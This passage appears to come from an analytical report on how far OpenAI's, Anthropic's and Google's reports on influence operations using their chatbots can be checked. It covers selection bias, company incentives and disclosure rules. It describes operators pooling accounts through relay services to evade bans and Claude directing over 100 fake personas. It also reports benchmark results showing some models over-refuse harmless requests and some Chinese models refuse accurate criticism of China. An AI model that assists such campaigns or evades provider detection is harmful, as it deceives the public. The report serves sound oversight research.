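Sellek said the project was a defensive experiment to study how people might misuse models with weak safeguards, and that the model chose the subjects and wording without direct human involvement. He conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta called the project an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and said its automated systems had removed most of them. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, Sellek also said that the accounts had only limited success in engaging users. He had a reason to play down their influence, since he denied that the project was an influence campaign.

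## How far can the providers' reports be checked?

Most of what the public knows about how influence operators use ChatGPT and Claude comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold the prompts and decide which cases to report. Outsiders can often check the material an operation published, but they rarely see the prompts its operators typed.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
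|---|---|---|
| A fake account posted the chatbot's text | The post, its date and the profile, while they stay online | That the chatbot wrote the text first |
| The operators ran a website or front organisation | The site, its domain record and any copied articles | That the banned users worked on it |
| A named firm did the work | Whether the firm exists and how it responds | The evidence connecting it to the chatbot accounts |
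| The operators worked from a particular country | Language mistakes and the locations of page managers | Connection data and the language of the prompts |
| The provider banned a cluster of accounts | Almost nothing | How many accounts there were and when it banned them |
| The published cases are the important ones | Nothing | What the provider left out |

In its June 2026 report on the campaign against American data centres, OpenAI reproduced posts and hashtags from X that readers could look up. But it described most of the prompts without quoting them, and it didn't say how many accounts it had banned. It also didn't name the Chinese technology company that it thinks employed the operators, so journalists can't ask that company for comment. The Inquirer could at least try to get a comment from Comm&Sense, the Philippine marketing firm that OpenAI did name.

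The number of banned accounts would be a poor measure of how many people were involved, because one person with tools for pooling or registering accounts could be behind a hundred bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers linked to China who pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts through a relay service. Another group tried to use a script that registers premium chatbot accounts and immediately cancels them.

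Readers can sometimes find contradictions by comparing parts of a report. OpenAI wrote that the data centre material appeared on multiple platforms, but it put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale rather than Category Two, saying it was on one platform. An outsider can't tell which statement is right. The discrepancy barely affects an assessment of the campaign's reach, since most of the posts got little or no engagement.

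### Confirmations, corrections and denials

The Radio Lengo Songo case has the best independent confirmation. All Eyes on Wagner's evidence came from outside Anthropic, so the case doesn't depend only on Anthropic's interpretation of its own records.

More often, outsiders confirm only the public part of a case. Code for Africa established that Dr Manuel Godsin, an expert the No Bell user invented, didn't exist, but it couldn't see the ChatGPT account behind his articles. The Council on Foreign Relations experts could confirm that the International Burke Institute had misused their names, but not that its promoters were in Russia.

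VIGINUM and independent researchers also corrected OpenAI about Stop News' supposed partnerships. They could catch the mistake because the evidence was on public websites. If OpenAI misread a private prompt, nobody outside the company could notice.

Those OpenAI accuses usually just deny it, as the Burke Institute did. In *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence*, published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the industry analyst Ma Jihua calls the data centre case a smear. The article argues that the accusation is baseless because OpenAI found no breakout. But a campaign can exist without finding an audience, and the article doesn't offer another explanation for the posts. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it had not read the report but rejected "groundless attacks", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used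 ChatGPT* (2026).

Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University looked for a coordinated Chinese effort against American data centres. "We haven't found much," he says in KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story. He says China's bot accounts don't post much about the subject, and its state media are more interested in promoting Chinese data centres. He can't rule out quiet payments to influencers, but he thinks the Americans who oppose data centres are real people with real opinions. His findings are compatible with OpenAI's, since a small campaign that hardly anyone saw would be easy to miss, but they are a reason not to treat OpenAI's case as a sign of something much larger.

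### Which operations get caught

A serious operator might avoid American chatbots altogether. TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories*, a newsletter article that draws on its author's own research, argues that hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude are badly suited to long operations because the companies can detect and shut down the operator. The author expects the important activity to move to small models on private machines, where periodic threat reports won't cover it. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), a paper about such models, suggests that these operations might be detectable without a provider's help, because the AI personas in its tests kept a remarkably consistent style across contexts.

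The operators a provider catches may not be typical even of those who use its chatbot. Suppose that 100 operations use the same chatbot (the figures are invented). Eighty have careless operators and reach 1,000 real people each. The other 20 have careful operators and reach 50,000 each. The provider catches half of the careless operations but only one of the careful ones.

| | All operations | Caught operations |
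|---|---|---|
| Careless | 80 | 40 |
| Careful | 20 | 1 |
| Share with careful operators | 20% | 2.4% |
| Average number of people reached | 10,800 | About 2,200 |

Even if the provider reported honestly on all 41 cases, readers would think that the average operation reached about a fifth as many people as it did, and that nearly all operators were careless.

The provider's choice of cases to publish can push the average the other way. If it published the careful operation and four of the careless ones, the average would be 10,800, matching the true figure. If it published the careful operation and only one careless one, the average would be 25,500, more than twice the true figure. Readers who don't know how many cases the provider left out can't correct for either effect.

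The example also assumes that careful operators reach more people, which may be wrong. Some may keep their audience small to avoid attention. And the operators of Dark Clark got a response from a member of the European Parliament even though they carelessly wrote up their work in ChatGPT.

Anthropic acknowledges that its September 2026 report covers the "most notable and novel" activity it has identified rather than typical misuse. OpenAI, by contrast, has published many operations that reached almost nobody. Comparing the two companies' cases therefore does not show that Claude attracts more capable operators than ChatGPT.

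### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI wants the United States to build more data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). The article calls the timing of OpenAI's report "convenient", because portraying the opposition as partly foreign suits the company.

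The report came out during a political argument about who was behind that opposition. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, had just asked for a briefing on possible Chinese influence. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, had accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. One was the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah, whose communications director says O'Leary claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Communist Party. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years.

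OpenAI described fake accounts and made-up fans of a YouTuber, but gave no evidence that China was paying local activists. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, still expected the findings to strengthen such claims. Ben Nimmo told reporters that the debate had existed before the operation and that he saw no sign the operators had influenced it. Experts quoted in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* also doubted the funding claims, and thought any foreign interference was probably just adding to existing tensions.

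OpenAI gave its own case the lowest rating on the scale, which a company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to do. But it also devoted a whole report to two campaigns with almost no audience, and in that report described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". Its commercial interest probably affected what it chose to publish and emphasise more than it affected the facts it reported.

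OpenAI had a more direct interest in the case of the accounts that claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, because it was investigating an attack on itself. It had no matching ChatGPT text, so it had to rely on the accounts' behaviour. Accounts from this group and from Tech and Tariffs quoted the same stranger's post, and OpenAI found that all the accounts quoting it looked fake, dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's involvement, which is some evidence that they were inauthentic. But X may have suspended them only for spam, and the suspensions made it harder for anyone else to examine the accounts.

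Anthropic's interests are somewhat different. It argues in the September report that the risks of AI will grow unless developers and others make models safer, and striking cases help it make that argument. It also says that none of the misuse involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). This would reassure customers, but only Anthropic can check it. The same report accuses seven Chinese competitors of distillation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Three US agencies also made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies that week.

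Both companies benefit if customers and lawmakers believe that they catch misuse and that it has little effect. Their evidence that they catch misuse is weak, because every case they publish is one that somebody caught, but the evidence that it has little effect is better, since anyone can check how many likes a post received. They have also published some findings that don't suit them. OpenAI reported that Storm-2035 and Stop News had returned after bans, and it gave Dark Clark the highest rating of any of its cases.

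### Google's findings on Gemini

Google's reports offer a partial check on the other providers' reports, because Google can see what operators ask its own models to do. In January 2025 it reported that Iranian, Chinese and Russian influence operators had all used Gemini, and that the Iranians used it most. It concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be", a line that appears in FDD's *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025).

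A year later, the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described similar work. Operators used Gemini to do research, translate and adapt material for local audiences, and produce articles and code. Google disabled their accounts and other assets, and used what it had learned to train its models to refuse such requests. It named Saudi Arabia alongside China, Iran and Russia as a source of political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. The May edition reported that operators had become better at building their own tools and were using more AI-generated narration.

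This broadly agrees with OpenAI's account of operators who use a chatbot for office work. But Google says it has not found the Gemini-generated material "in the wild", whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have traced many posts and articles to their models. Operators may publish less of what they make with Gemini, or edit it more. Google's investigators may also search less thoroughly, and online searches would not find printed posters.

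The companies' reports also differ on whether influence campaigns have been automated. Google saw no successful automation of these campaigns in the activity it reviewed for February. Anthropic had already described a service in which Claude directed over 100 personas. The companies may have seen different operators.

Google gives outsiders less to check than OpenAI or Anthropic do. The passages on Gemini and influence operations in its February and May reports contain no sample posts, account totals or named campaigns. Google names one campaign elsewhere, the pro-Russian Operation Overload, which it observed by monitoring the open internet. Google found videos in which someone had apparently cloned real journalists' voices and added false messages to genuine footage, but didn't say Gemini had produced them. Its conclusion that AI has brought no breakthrough is therefore another company judgement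 that outsiders can't easily test.

Google gives more precise figures for YouTube than for Gemini. Its *TAG Bulletin* (2025) lists separate campaigns with the number of channels Google closed in each, such as 2,497 in one linked to China and 88 in one linked to Azerbaijan. Publishing an account count for each Gemini campaign would be a small change, though account pooling would make it less informative than the YouTube figures.

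### Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Microsoft's main contributions were about Storm-2035's websites and hackers who used OpenAI's models. Neither concerned Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot. Meta published the number of accounts and followers in the Iranian network it removed in August 2026, but these figures describe Instagram and don't show how anyone used Meta AI. X belongs to the same group as xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, but X's announcement about its October suspensions concerned only the platform.

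Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral release some of their models as open-weight files, which other people can run themselves. Even if these companies disclosed everything they saw, their reports would not cover the use of those copies.

Information about the use of Chinese models in influence operations has come from other sources, such as John Mark Dougan's leaked files and the reports of the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing off its answers as their own. If that is true, an operator who chose a Chinese chatbot to avoid American investigators might have had his prompts sent to Anthropic anyway. However, Anthropic competes with both companies, and CyberScoop's example involves surveillance footage rather than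 propaganda.

Outsiders need no one's permission to test whether a model will help with an influence operation. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers, framing the request in four ways. Most of the models helped with state influence operations at least some of the time. The models that refused more propaganda also tended to refuse harmless claims, so their resistance was partly general caution.

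Refusals can also have a political cause. With one exception, Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to write accurate claims critical of China than comparable harmless ones. A high refusal rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a developer is protecting the public from propaganda. The test also doesn't measure whether a provider would notice or ban an operator.

### Duties to disclose

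*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compares the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI on referring users' chats to the authorities. US law allows companies to disclose chats in an emergency but does not require them to, so the six companies' policies differ by choice. A batch of fake comments about tariffs would rarely be an emergency, and a confidential referral wouldn't help researchers check a provider's report.

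The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to some of their data. Researchers could use this data to study an operation's posts and audience. To connect the posts to prompts, they would also need the chatbot provider's records, and the requirement applies to a chatbot only if it counts as one of the largest platforms or search engines.

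Outside researchers have asked for more than the law requires. In *Propagandists are using AI too*, published shortly after OpenAI's first influence report, Goldstein and DiResta (2024) argued that such reporting and data sharing should become the industry norm. Both had worked with OpenAI researchers on the 2023 forecast about language models and propaganda. They also wanted the public to "rightsize" the threat, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to report routinely, as social media companies learned to do over the past decade. She argues that consistent reports would give journalists and researchers leads and help other companies act.

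Regular reports would make it easier to compare one period with another, but they would still contain only what the providers chose to include. Sharing data with researchers would allow more checking, because they could search for published copies of an operation's content that the provider had missed and test its claim that the operation had little reach.

Providers have good reasons not to publish everything. Releasing the private messages that the MEK network gave Claude could expose people in Iran to arrest. Full publication would also have revealed the scripts and research of Real America's Voice, the television network that OpenAI banned by mistake. Vetted researchers could examine such records under confidentiality rules, but the records would still have to be kept secure, and each person given access would add to the risk of a leak.
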